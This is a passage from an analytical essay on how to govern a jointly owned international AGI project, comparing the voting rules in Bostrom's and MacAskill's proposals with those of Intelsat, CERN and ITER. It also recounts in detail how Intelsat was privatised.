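A project limited to MacAskill's nine countries would therefore be about as unequal as share ownership. A project with ITER's members would be much less unequal, because they include China and India. Bostrom accepts that governments could design something more inclusive than his model, but doubts that those who now have the power and money would agree to it.

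The coefficient for share ownership is also a poor guide to control. If a few founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes, as at Anthropic, and the other votes are as unequal as share ownership in general, the coefficient for votes is between 0.95 and 0.96, about the same as for the American project. Fund managers concentrate votes further. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares them to elected politicians, who also decide for other people, though savers can replace a fund manager only by moving their money.

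The figures also leave out taxes. Bostrom expects taxes to spread the gains from AI more widely, since governments would tax both the company's profits and their own citizens' dividends. The host country would probably collect the most.

### Can the host override the shareholders?

If a foreign government bought a fifth of AGI Corp, the United States could still seize the company, but Bostrom argues that American law protects property better than it protects international agreements. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other governments then have no remedy in American courts. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing in 1943 and 1944 to cooperate on atomic energy during and after the war, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can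 sue.

One of Bostrom's own examples shows the limits of compensation. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US army seized the land in 1876–77 after the discovery of gold. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal in 1980 and awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money, which has since grown to about $2 billion, because they want the land. A government that bought shares to influence how a company used AGI might also find compensation inadequate, especially if it came years later.

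The United States can also restrict foreign owners without buying them out. Its officials can limit foreign holdings and voting rights when they review an investment, and it has used emergency laws to freeze foreign assets. According to Algon, Bostrom takes the strong demand for American bonds as a sign that investors trust the country to keep its financial commitments, but bondholders only need to be repaid and have no voting rights to protect.

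Bostrom therefore adds some practical deterrents. Influential Americans who owned shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure, and the company could put some of its data centres abroad. Several countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signals. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four signals, six countries would have to stop sending to shut the system down.

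That would give each of the nine countries an equal vote on a shutdown, whatever it had invested, much as CERN's Council gives its member states equal votes on other matters. It would probably also require an agreement between governments, and the United States would have to let foreigners switch off its most important computers.

The protection would be even weaker in a country where investors trusted the courts less. When a reader raised the case of China, Bostrom replied that this made the model less likely to come about there but no less desirable.

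### Poor countries and early investors

Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person. He argues that they would have even less under an American government project or a privately held company, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them.

Those shares would be expensive. Estonia has a full vote at CERN and pays 0.17 per cent of the members' contributions, or 2.1 million francs a year. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 0.17 per cent of the company would cost about $2.5 billion. Estonia could sell the shares later, perhaps at a profit, but it would have almost no influence while the founders kept their majority. The comparison is less one-sided for India, which pays CERN more than many full members do but has no vote there. India could at least buy votes in a company that sold ordinary voting shares.

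Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that they acted under the existing rules, and that confiscating their gains afterwards would be a mistake. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 per cent on gains above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 per cent.

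### Would shareholders stop a dangerous project?

Bostrom expects AGI Corp's owners to care about more than profit because they have to live in the world that its products change. The company's charter could allow its directors to put the public good first. Bostrom also points out that a dangerous model would need the consent of both the company and the host government, whereas a model from a government laboratory would need only the government's.

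He concedes that competition weakens this restraint, because a company that holds back a product may lose the business to another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more worrying economic model, in which firms race to build AGI once the market is large enough, even though they can expect to lose by achieving it. If that is right, shareholders could fully understand the danger and still fund the race. The host could respond by licensing only one company, which Bostrom's model allows, but that company's leaders would then be more powerful.

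The two vetoes are an advantage over a government laboratory, but not necessarily over a treaty organisation. ITER's Council also needs the host's agreement on nuclear safety, as well as the support of enough other members. In AGI Corp, whoever controlled the company would have one veto and the host would have the other. If a foreign government owned a fifth of the shares and feared a new model, it would have to persuade the controlling party or the host to stop the model.

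## Would the largest contributor join an AI project, and would the votes bind it?

A country that could build advanced AI by itself has little reason to join a project in which its partners can outvote it, but those partners have little reason to pay unless they can. Shareholders who dislike a company's terms can sell their shares, but governments in a joint project need terms that both sides will accept at the start. They also need some assurance that the largest member will keep to those terms after the others have paid.

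William MacAskill's plan of January 2026 prioritizes getting the largest member to join. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a few decisions while letting the United States run the project day to day. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version that this underrepresents most of the world's people. He thinks it may still be the best feasible option, assuming such a project needs the United States and the United States would not accept less influence.

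### Who could decide what under MacAskill's plan

Votes would follow equity, but companies and individuals that bought equity would get no votes:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without the project's permission or attacked its members. These countries would split half of the 10 per cent equally and the other half by population. It is unclear whether they could vote, because Forethought's draft treaty ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a members-only benefit.

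Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. It would have all the voting power on these questions under the Banzhaf index, because the other countries' votes could never change a result. Some founders might not even have a seat on the board, which would be limited to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 per cent.

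For major decisions, MacAskill's summary sets two conditions: two-thirds of the votes, and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty has a longer list of major decisions than the summary. It includes:

- which company develops the AI;
- the limits on the values and loyalties the AI may have;
- when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
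- who may join, and which outsiders are in good standing;
- amending the treaty and enforcing it.

But the draft requires only two-thirds of the votes for these decisions. It omits the condition about founders.

If all the equity carried votes, the omission would do limited damage. The United States, with 52 per cent, would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other founders have 15 between them, so it would need nearly all of them or some help from other countries. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, however, only 77 points of equity would carry votes, and the American share would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is over two-thirds. If the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carried no votes either, it would be 52 ÷ 67, or 77.6 per cent.

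The United States might also start with two-thirds of the votes, whoever bought the equity later. The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs. Unless unsold equity carried votes, the United States would start with 67.5 per cent of the votes and keep at least two-thirds until other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity. Before then, it could choose the company and set the first limits on the AI's values.

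With two-thirds of the votes, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. MacAskill's examples of limits on the AI's values include a ban on loyalty to any single country or person. The United States could remove that ban against the wishes of everyone it was meant to protect.

The condition about founders would prevent this, because it does not depend on who buys equity. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five others. Even with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, it would still need at least one of the four countries MacAskill includes for their place in the chip supply chain (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). Those four could block any major decision by voting together. MacAskill probably left the condition out of the draft by accident, since he presents the draft as a fuller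 version of the same proposal and warns that many of the details are likely to be wrong.

The drafters could also require two-thirds of all the equity, whether or not it carried votes. The United States would then always need another 14.7 points from other voters. But if companies held 23 points without votes, other voters would hold only 25, and any group with more than 10.3 of them could block a decision. Selling equity to companies would then make the project harder to run, rather than easier for one member to control.

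Some important decisions are missing from both lists. Members would promise not to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model outside the project unless the project approved, but the draft doesn't count that approval or a change in the limit as a major decision. The United States could apparently use its simple majority to let its own companies train larger models, as long as they accepted checks to confirm that the models could not automate much AI research. It could also decide alone when to start the project's next training run, although two-thirds of the votes would have to agree on a general safety policy for such runs.

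All these rules would be interim, as Intelsat's were in 1964. The draft requires permanent arrangements by 2045 or within five years of the development of AGI, whichever comes first. Intelsat's European members expected to be stronger by the time they renegotiated, but MacAskill's founders might be negotiating with a country that had led the development of AGI and might no longer need them.

### Six members under the older rules

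To compare the rules of Intelsat, CERN and ITER, suppose that six states set up an AI project. A contributes 50 per cent, B 15, C 12, D 10, E 8 and F 5. All six attend every meeting and nobody abstains.

Under Intelsat's interim rules of 1964, an important decision needs A's votes plus 12.5 points, or 62.5 in all. A and B together have 65, which is enough. A and C have 62, half a point too few, but A can win with any two of the others, since even E and F add 13. The other five cannot pass anything without A. B and at least three others have to vote together to stop A.

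Under the permanent rules of 1971, no member has more than 40 per cent of the votes. A's surplus of 10 points goes to the others in equal parts, so the votes become 40, 17, 14, 12, 10 and 7. A decision passes with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all the governors but three. The second route took seventeen governors on Intelsat's board of about twenty, but it takes only three on a board of six. D, E and F could therefore spend the project's money with 29 per cent of the votes, and A, B and C could then reverse the decision.

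A smaller project that copies the rule therefore has to rescale it. Seventeen out of twenty is 85 per cent, and the closest equivalent on a board of six is five governors. A could then pass a decision with any three partners, and the other five could overrule A only if they all agreed.

The minimum of four governors is also a stricter requirement on a small board, since four is two-thirds of a board of six but only a fifth of a board of twenty. If the drafters reduced the minimum to two, A could win with B and any one of C, D or E. That change would raise B's share of the voting power from 14 to 20 per cent and cut F's from 14 to 8 per cent. The drafters would have to decide whether the minimum was meant to protect small contributors or only to keep one or two large ones from acting alone.

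Under CERN's budget procedure, the states that support a budget in the Finance Committee must provide 70 per cent of the contributions. A provides half, so it can block the committee's recommendation alone and delay the budget. But if the committee refuses twice, the Council can vote with one vote per state, and any four of the six states can adopt the budget, even if A votes against it.

F contributes 5 per cent of the money but can block any decision that ITER's Council must make unanimously, such as those on the total budget and the choice of Director-General.

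| Rule | What it takes to pass a decision | Ways to pass, out of 64 | A's voting power | Can A block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat 1964, important decisions | A and B, or A and any two others | 27 | 61% | Yes |
| Intelsat 1971, unchanged | Any three | 42 | 17% | No |
| Intelsat 1971, rescaled with a minimum of four | A and any three others, or all five others | 17 | 30% | No |
| CERN budget, committee | A and any three others | 16 | 35% | Yes, for a time |
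| CERN budget, final vote | Any four | 22 | 17% | No |
| ITER, unanimous decisions | All six | 1 | 17% | Yes, and so can anyone else |

The third column shows how many of the 64 possible combinations of six members' yes-or-no votes pass a decision, which the Banzhaf index does not measure. All six members have equal voting power under the unchanged 1971 rule, in CERN's final vote and under ITER's unanimity, but 42 combinations pass a decision under the 1971 rule and only one does under ITER's. A government that mainly fears misuse of AI might prefer ITER's rule, while one that fears falling behind a rival would find it dangerous.

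A would presumably choose the 1964 rule, and the others would choose the rescaled 1971 rule or CERN's. MacAskill's two conditions for major decisions fall between these preferences. If all six members were founders, A would need the support of any three partners, as in the rescaled 1971 rule, but the other five could not overrule A.

His rule for ordinary decisions, however, requires only a simple majority. With 50 per cent, A needs at least one partner to reach it. The United States would have 52 per cent, so it could decide most questions alone. If it gave up two points, its partners would have a say in ordinary decisions for the first time, but it would need only one of them to agree and could probably find one.

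### Why the United States might join

MacAskill lists benefits for the United States, including money, foreign talent, a secure supply of chips and some protection against one person or group gaining too much power.

The smaller founders' money may be the weakest reason for the largest contributor to join. MacAskill estimates that if present trends continue, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the eight smaller founders together paid 15 per cent of that, in line with their equity, they would provide $150 billion. Anthropic's public share sale raised more than half as much without giving any government a vote on how the company uses its models.

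Chips matter more, because money can't quickly replace the machines that ASML makes in the Netherlands. MacAskill suggests that the other founders could form a coalition before approaching Washington. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, to bar their citizens from American AI projects, or to close their markets to American AI. They could also start their own AGI project, much as European governments founded Airbus to compete with Boeing.

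He admits that many of these steps seem unlikely now, but he thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that the first country to build it could leave the others powerless. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little. But that also makes the offer less attractive to its partners. They would need stronger threats to demand a real share of ordinary decisions, and the concessions they could get without them might be too small to make joining worthwhile.

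MacAskill distinguishes two situations. In the first, American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and sharing the cost is a relatively important reason to join. In the second, they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and they would give up much more for a safer outcome. He thinks an international project is more likely in the second situation, but that the first is more likely to arise.

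He has also become less sure that such a project is desirable. According to Forethought's newsletter, he now thinks it more likely that any intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI do what its users and makers intend.

### What American officials have said

The American government spent much of 2026 opposing international bodies for AI. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chain for chips and AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the administration rejected a global framework for governing AI and offered partnerships among free-market economies instead. Helberg also argued that countries should not try to build every layer of the technology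 at home.

*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the White House was planning to ask the other G20 countries, at the December leaders' summit in Miami, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Also in September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States completely rejected any global system for controlling superintelligence. He saw no grounds for pausing the technology or restricting it through new international structures, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

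President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

These officials were objecting to bodies that would supervise or restrict AI. None was responding to an offer of 52 per cent of a jointly owned developer, and Helberg's partnerships suggest that the administration wants allied help with chips. But MacAskill's plan also includes the kind of restriction they reject, because it would forbid members to train the largest models outside the project. Dropping that ban would make the plan easier for Washington to accept, but it would also remove the monopoly on AGI, which MacAskill considers one of the two main sources of the project's value.

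China seems more open to international oversight. It does not oppose oversight within the United Nations framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but MacAskill's project would be outside that framework. He would invite China to buy equity, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founders partly to make the project easier for China to accept. Yet even if China bought all 23 per cent, it could not block a major decision alone, and it would have no say in the founders' separate vote.

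MacAskill wrote the plan so that a detailed design would exist if some event suddenly changed governments' minds, rather than to suit the politics of 2026. The officials' statements make an agreement with the present administration look unlikely, but they are weak evidence about what the United States would do after a serious AI accident or a Chinese breakthrough.

### What other governments are paying for

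European governments have started projects that do not depend on American membership. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* reported that France, Germany and the European Commission were already planning a non-profit laboratory, which they expected to launch in the first quarter of 2026. This was probably the forerunner of the European Future AI Initiative, which seven countries and the Commission launched in December 2026. It should begin work in 2027. If so, the project gained members but launched about nine months late, even without an American veto to negotiate.

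The founders want the laboratory to do research that is too long-term for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities. According to the Élysée, it will begin with more than €1 billion, and the Commission has promised to speed up approval of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form for joint projects between EU countries. In an EDIC, the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much companies contribute. If this rule covers the whole laboratory, the private partners' €800 million cannot give them a majority. They could still run the laboratory if the consortium only pools the states' computing time.

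The EU's planned AI gigafactories are much larger. According to the German broadcaster DW, the EU and its member states are to provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. Eighteen countries have signed a joint procurement agreement for them, and up to four projects could each receive as much as €500 million from the EU, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*.

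The gigafactories' rules give industry the leading role, although von der Leyen compared the projects to CERN. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". A government that pays mainly by ordering computing time is a customer, and may care more about price and delivery date than about a vote.

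The Commission has also put €107 million into RAISE, an institute that helps researchers use AI in science, according to Semafor's *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China*.

Governments other than the United States will therefore pay for joint AI projects, but on a smaller scale than MacAskill has in mind. The gigafactories' €30 billion, two-thirds of it private, is less than a quarter of what his eight smaller founders might have to raise for one training run. Only two of the seven countries in the European laboratory, Germany and the Netherlands, are among his founders. France would have to pay to join MacAskill's project later.

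At first, a country could probably belong to both projects. The European laboratory's 100 million GPU hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Even if the laboratory spent all five years' hours on one model, the total would stay below MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷. With chips twice as fast, the total would exceed the limit, and the laboratory would need permission from a body in which the United States had a majority.

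Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) supports cooperation among European and other governments, arguing that none of them can match the United States or China alone but that together they can keep some technological independence. The alternative is a deal with American companies. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks proposals for Europe to contribute its industrial data and expertise while relying on American models, because she expects this to make Europe more dependent.

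Her objection is to integration with companies, but it also applies to a treaty organisation in which one member makes nearly all the decisions. A government that wants only a financial return can buy shares in American AI companies. MacAskill's project would also offer a vote on major decisions, and the value of that vote depends on whether the United States would comply when outvoted.

### What would hold the largest member to a vote

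The United States could lose few votes under MacAskill's rules because it could block any decision. Its partners could not order it to do anything, but they could refuse to approve something it wanted, such as releasing a model. The danger is that the United States would then release the model anyway.

The draft makes enforcement a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States, with at least 52 per cent, could therefore veto any penalty for its own breach, even if the drafters restored the condition about founders. They could remove this veto by suspending the vote of any member accused of a breach, although that member could still ignore the penalty.

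The draft also has no clause on leaving the project or on failing to pay. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that lacks an exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. That would give the partners a legal argument against leaving, but Congress could still pass a law that overrode the treaty inside the United States.

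Under the draft, the other members could punish the United States more easily for leaving than for breaking the rules. If it left, it would have no votes, so the others could declare it not in good standing and cut off AI-related trade, including the Dutch machines. As a member, it could veto the penalty, so a government that wanted to break the rules would do better to stay.

CERN's and ITER's rules on leaving would help only a little. If A gave notice and left the six-member project, as CERN's members can, the others would have to double their contributions to keep the budget the same, and B's share would rise from 15 per cent of the cost to 30. The others could outvote A on the budget in the final vote and then be unable to afford it if A left.

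An AI project could instead copy ITER's stricter rules, but a promise not to leave for ten years would outlast several generations of chips and might itself keep the United States from joining.

Taking away the vote of a member that stops paying is also a weak penalty for the largest contributor, which might not miss it. A owes half the budget each year, so under CERN's two-year limit on arrears it could withhold the equivalent of the project's full budget for one year before it lost its vote, leaving the other members short of money.

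The members could reduce this risk by paying in stages. If each training run began only when every founder had deposited its share, no member could lose more than its contribution to one run. Selling the equity in stages would fit this arrangement. But any founder could then stop the next run by withholding its deposit, so each run would in effect need unanimous consent, as at ITER, whatever the voting rules were. The drafters could let other members cover a missing deposit, which would work if Canada withheld its share but probably not if the United States did.

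The third possibility is that the largest member keeps the machines. MacAskill would put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founders' territory. The United States would pay for a little over half, so it would have roughly what it paid for on its own soil. If it left, it would lose little hardware, and the companies most likely to hold the development contract (MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are American or American-owned.

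The partners would have more leverage over the United States if it placed more of its machines abroad. If it paid for 52 per cent of the project's computing power but hosted only 30 per cent, it would lose 22 per cent of the total by leaving, which might deter it. But the partners would then host more machines than they had paid for, and the United States would need some assurance that they would not seize them. The model weights held by American companies raise a further difficulty, because a member with a complete copy of the trained model could abandon some hardware and still keep most of what the project had produced.

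MacAskill's summary therefore adds shut-off switches held by every founder and model files divided among the founders, but the draft treaty contains neither. Without them, the partners' leverage would come mostly from supplying goods that the United States still needed, such as chipmaking machines. That might be enough in the early years, but it would be much less reliable if the project succeeded and AI helped the United States learn to make those goods itself.

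## Did weighted control lead to Intelsat's privatisation?

In July 2001 Intelsat's members transferred their satellites to a private company. The evidence suggests they did so mainly because of competition, which would have put similar pressure on an organisation with equal votes. Investors' votes also could not have decided the matter alone, because each state had one vote in the Assembly that approved the change. The cause matters for a joint AI project because, if voting by investment led to the privatisation, a project that earned revenue and copied the rule might also be privatised.

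### From protected system to private company

Intelsat began with some protection against rivals. Under Article XIV of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, a member that wanted a separate satellite system for international public traffic first had to consult the Assembly of Parties. The Assembly considered whether the system would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", but it could only make recommendations, and had to do so within six months. For a domestic system, a member had to consult only the Board, and only about technical compatibility.

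This was enough while governments wanted a monopoly. Intelsat was the only wholesale supplier of some global services in the 1970s and early 1980s, according to *Telecommunications* (Hecker, 2005), testimony to Congress by its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required competing international systems, and American customers could start using them. PanAmSat, the first private company to attempt a global system, began launching satellites in 1988. Fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s.

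Intelsat moved some of its satellites into a separate company, New Skies Satellites, before it privatised the rest. Hecker dates this to about a year before the privatisation. That seems too late, because New Skies was operating by the end of 1998. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a company, supervised by a small intergovernmental body.

Congress passed the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications (ORBIT) Act in March 2000, after that announcement. According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), the Act required a board largely independent of the old Signatories, an end to Intelsat's legal privileges and a sale of shares to the public. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could enforce these terms by refusing the licences the company needed to serve American customers. The European Commission warned in August 2000 that this might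 conflict with American trade commitments, but Intelsat met the terms and no dispute followed.

The Assembly approved the necessary treaty changes on 17 November 2000 (Ireland, Department of Foreign Affairs, *Amendments to the Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 2009). The amendments could have taken effect as early as 17 July 2001, but they did not come into force until 30 November 2004. Intelsat transferred nearly all its financial assets and liabilities to the new company, Intelsat Ltd, on 18 July 2001. For more than three years, the company therefore ran the satellites while the treaty formally in force still named the intergovernmental organisation as their owner.

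The 1971 treaty gave amendments only eighteen months to take effect, so these amendments would have lapsed in May 2002. But the Assembly had removed that limit in 1995, as the text in the Government of Colombia's *Decreto 1472 de 2002* (2002) shows.

### Who had to approve the change

Under Article XVII, an amendment first needed the support of two-thirds of the states present and voting in the Assembly. Governments then had to ratify it, and either of two groups was large enough:

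- two-thirds of the member states, if they also held two-thirds of the investment shares; or
- 85 per cent of the member states, whatever they had invested.

Intelsat had 148 members by the time of the transfer, so the first route required 99 states and the second required 126. A few large investors therefore could not have privatised Intelsat by themselves.

The largest investors would also have found it hard to prevent privatisation. In July 2001, the nine former Signatories with the largest holdings had 51.6 per cent of the company between them. Their governments could have blocked the first route by refusing to ratify, but the other 139 states could still have used the second. To block both, the nine governments would have needed at least 14 more states to join them.

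The Board, where votes depended on investment, could give the Assembly its views on an amendment, and the large investors presumably had influence in private. But at least 99 governments had to agree, and most of them had invested little. Many were poor countries with few alternatives to Intelsat. Their votes probably help explain why the amendments included guarantees of continued service.

Once enough states had ratified, the amendments applied to the rest as well. Ireland did not accept them until June 2007, but they had applied to it since November 2004.

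### Owners, customers and gatekeepers

Intelsat's Signatories owned and used its satellites, and many were also government telephone companies that decided whether other satellite operators could enter their home markets. If this conflict of interest drove the privatisation, excluded rivals should have campaigned for it, and their access to those markets should have improved once the Signatories gave up their ownership.

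Intelsat's rivals campaigned for its privatisation. Hecker reports that they feared the Signatories would favour Intelsat and also objected to its immunity from lawsuits and its freedom from tax in many countries. Congress evidently shared the concern about the Signatories, since the ORBIT Act was meant to separate the company from its former Signatories.

Access to foreign markets improved while the Signatories still owned most of Intelsat. Former Signatories still held 76.6 per cent in May 2004. That year GAO interviewed five satellite companies and six scholars and lawyers. Most said that foreign markets had become more open, and credited World Trade Organization agreements and the privatisation of national telephone companies. Several said that the improvement had started before the ORBIT Act. Only one company thought the Act itself had helped, by encouraging telephone companies to consider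 other suppliers.

Intelsat's competitors wanted it privatised because of the conflict of interest, but weighted voting did not cause that conflict. With equal votes, a telephone company that owned part of Intelsat would still have gained by keeping rivals out. Tying investment to use did sharpen the conflict for the largest customers, since they had the most capital at stake.

### Shares that followed use

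A member that moved its calls from satellites to cables lost part of its investment share, and votes with it. The countries with the best alternatives might therefore have lost influence over Intelsat and then lost interest in keeping it. The holdings did change a great deal between the first quotas and the privatisation:

| Country and its Signatory in 2001 | Quota, 1964 (per cent) | Share of the company, July 2001 | Share, May 2004 |
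|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| India (VSNL) | Not a founder | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| France (France Telecom) | 6.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Norway (Telenor) | Under 2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom (British Telecom) | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Canada (Teleglobe) | 3.75 | 3.8 | Under 1 |
| Germany (Deutsche Telekom) | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Italy (Telecom Italia) | 2.2 | 2.8 | None |
| Brazil (Embratel) | Not a founder | 2.3 | None |

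The American share fell by almost two-thirds and the British by more than half, while India became the second-largest investor. But Canada's share hardly changed and Italy's rose, although both countries had access to cables. Much of the American decline must also have come from more than a hundred new members, who would have joined even without competition.

The members could have changed the share formula without privatising Intelsat. In April 1995 the Signatories amended the clauses on requests for larger or smaller shares and on the minimum holding.

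The formula may have contributed to privatisation by giving Signatories that expected to use Intelsat less a financial reason to prefer a company. A Signatory whose share fell gave up that part at depreciated cost, whereas a company shareholder could sell shares for whatever a buyer would pay. This is an inference from the rules, and the governments gave a different reason for privatisation.

### The end of the monopoly

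The governments wrote in the preamble to the amendments that "increased competition in the provision of telecommunications services" had made the transfer necessary. The timing is consistent with this, as rivals arrived from 1988 onwards and Intelsat announced its privatisation in 1999. According to Hecker, people inside the organisation had also concluded that decisions between governments took too long for a fast-changing market.

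Weighted voting was probably not what slowed Intelsat down. The Board, which used weighted voting, met at least four times a year, more often than the Assembly or the Meeting of Signatories, where each member had one vote.

Competition also hurt Intelsat because it had to charge the same prices everywhere. When rivals forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Forethought gives this as one reason developed countries stopped supporting the organisation. The problem came from the pricing rule, and equal votes would hardly have solved it, since most members were developing countries that benefited from uniform prices.

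### American aims after the Cold War

Forethought's other reason is that the United States no longer needed satellites to win influence in developing countries after the Cold War. But American policy began to change in 1984, before the Cold War ended, so its end cannot explain why the United States admitted competitors.

It may help explain why the United States later went further and pressed for privatisation. By then Intelsat's membership no longer followed Cold War lines. The Soviet Union joined on 18 July 1991, ten years before the transfer, followed by Cuba in 2000 and North Korea in 2001.

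The United States did not have enough investment to get its way by voting. Comsat held 21.8 per cent of the company in 2001, which suggests that it was well short of even the third needed to block the first route to ratification. The American government could apply more pressure through licences, because Intelsat could not do without the American market. Intelsat had already announced its privatisation when the ORBIT Act became law, so the Act probably influenced the terms more than the decision, though members may have expected the law.

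### What happened to similar organisations

Two other satellite organisations had similar rules, which tied investment and board votes to use of the system. Inmarsat, which served ships, became a company in 1999, and Eutelsat, which served Europe, became one in 2001. CERN, where each member state has one vote, remains an intergovernmental organisation.

These cases alone cannot separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the market. The three organisations with weighted votes all sold communications in competition with others, and CERN sold no commercial service. Two further comparisons help:

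| Organisation | Votes | Did it sell a service against competitors? | Privatised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, Inmarsat, Eutelsat | Weighted on the board | Yes | Yes |
| National telephone companies | One government owner, so no votes between states | Increasingly | Many were |
| International Monetary Fund | Weighted | No | No |
| CERN | Equal | No | No |

Many governments sold their telephone companies in the same period, although those companies were not controlled by votes among states. The International Monetary Fund, which does not operate in a commercial market, has had weighted votes since the 1940s and has never been privatised. Privatisation therefore coincides with a commercial market in all of these cases, but with weighted voting only in some.

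Eutelsat also helps to separate the effect of competition from that of American pressure. The ORBIT Act called for the privatisation of Intelsat and Inmarsat but not of Eutelsat, whose members privatised it anyway. Competition explains more of the pattern than either the voting rule or the Act, though a handful of organisations can't prove this, particularly when the three satellite bodies could copy one another.

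### How investment shares became company shares

Weighted investment made Intelsat's conversion into a company easier, because the members already had an agreed measure of who owned what. Each Signatory received shares in Intelsat Ltd in proportion to its investment. So did some investors that were not Signatories, which together held 13.9 per cent of the company at the start. Intelsat Ltd was a holding company in Bermuda, with an American subsidiary that held the American licences.

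The new shares were no longer tied to how much each owner used the satellites, so an owner could stop using the satellites and keep its shares, or sell its shares and continue using the satellites. Telecom Italia and Embratel had sold all their shares by May 2004.

Congress had wanted Intelsat to sell shares to the public by October 2001, but Congress and the FCC postponed the deadline three times. Intelsat registered for a public sale in March 2004. According to Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004), the sale would bring the first true public ownership of a former intergovernmental satellite organisation. Intelsat withdrew the registration in May. A law passed that October let it skip the public sale if former Signatories no longer held most of the company.

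Four private investors bought the whole company in January 2005, and in April the FCC ruled that Intelsat had met the terms of the ORBIT Act, according to SpaceNews (2005). The sale ended the Signatories' ownership three and a half years after the conversion.

### What survived of the public duties

The intergovernmental body that remained is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, now known as ITSO. Each member state has one vote. ITSO's job is to make sure the company follows three Core Principles: maintain global coverage and connections, serve "lifeline" customers (those with contracts guaranteeing continued service) and give all users fair access. The company accepted these duties in a contract, the Public Services Agreement.

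ITSO paid its costs for the first twelve years from assets it had kept at the transfer. After that, Intelsat had to fund ITSO, its own supervisor, and the two were to negotiate the amount in good faith. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) describes how this arrangement broke down. Two three-year funding agreements covered 2013 to 2019, but Intelsat then paid less than the budget ITSO's Assembly had approved. ITSO started arbitration in late 2019, and Intelsat's bankruptcy halted the case before a final ruling. Some member states supported ITSO in the meantime, and ITSO still owed them money in October 2025. The lifeline contract was no longer in force.

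This is one side's account of a dispute over money, and Intelsat might explain its payments differently. Even so, ITSO clearly had far fewer resources than Intelsat. ITSO's fund for disputes was about $620,000, while the Luxembourg satellite operator SES agreed in 2024 to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion.

ITSO's members also had trouble protecting the orbital positions and radio frequencies that they had registered for Intelsat. In 2007 they voted for an amendment to reserve these for operators that accepted public duties, in case the company gave them up, misused them or went bankrupt. The amendment took nearly ten years to come into force, on 16 January 2017. By then the members had lost the rights to one position over the Pacific, and four days earlier American officials had asked to cancel the rights to another, according to ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article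 XII (C)(II)* (2018).

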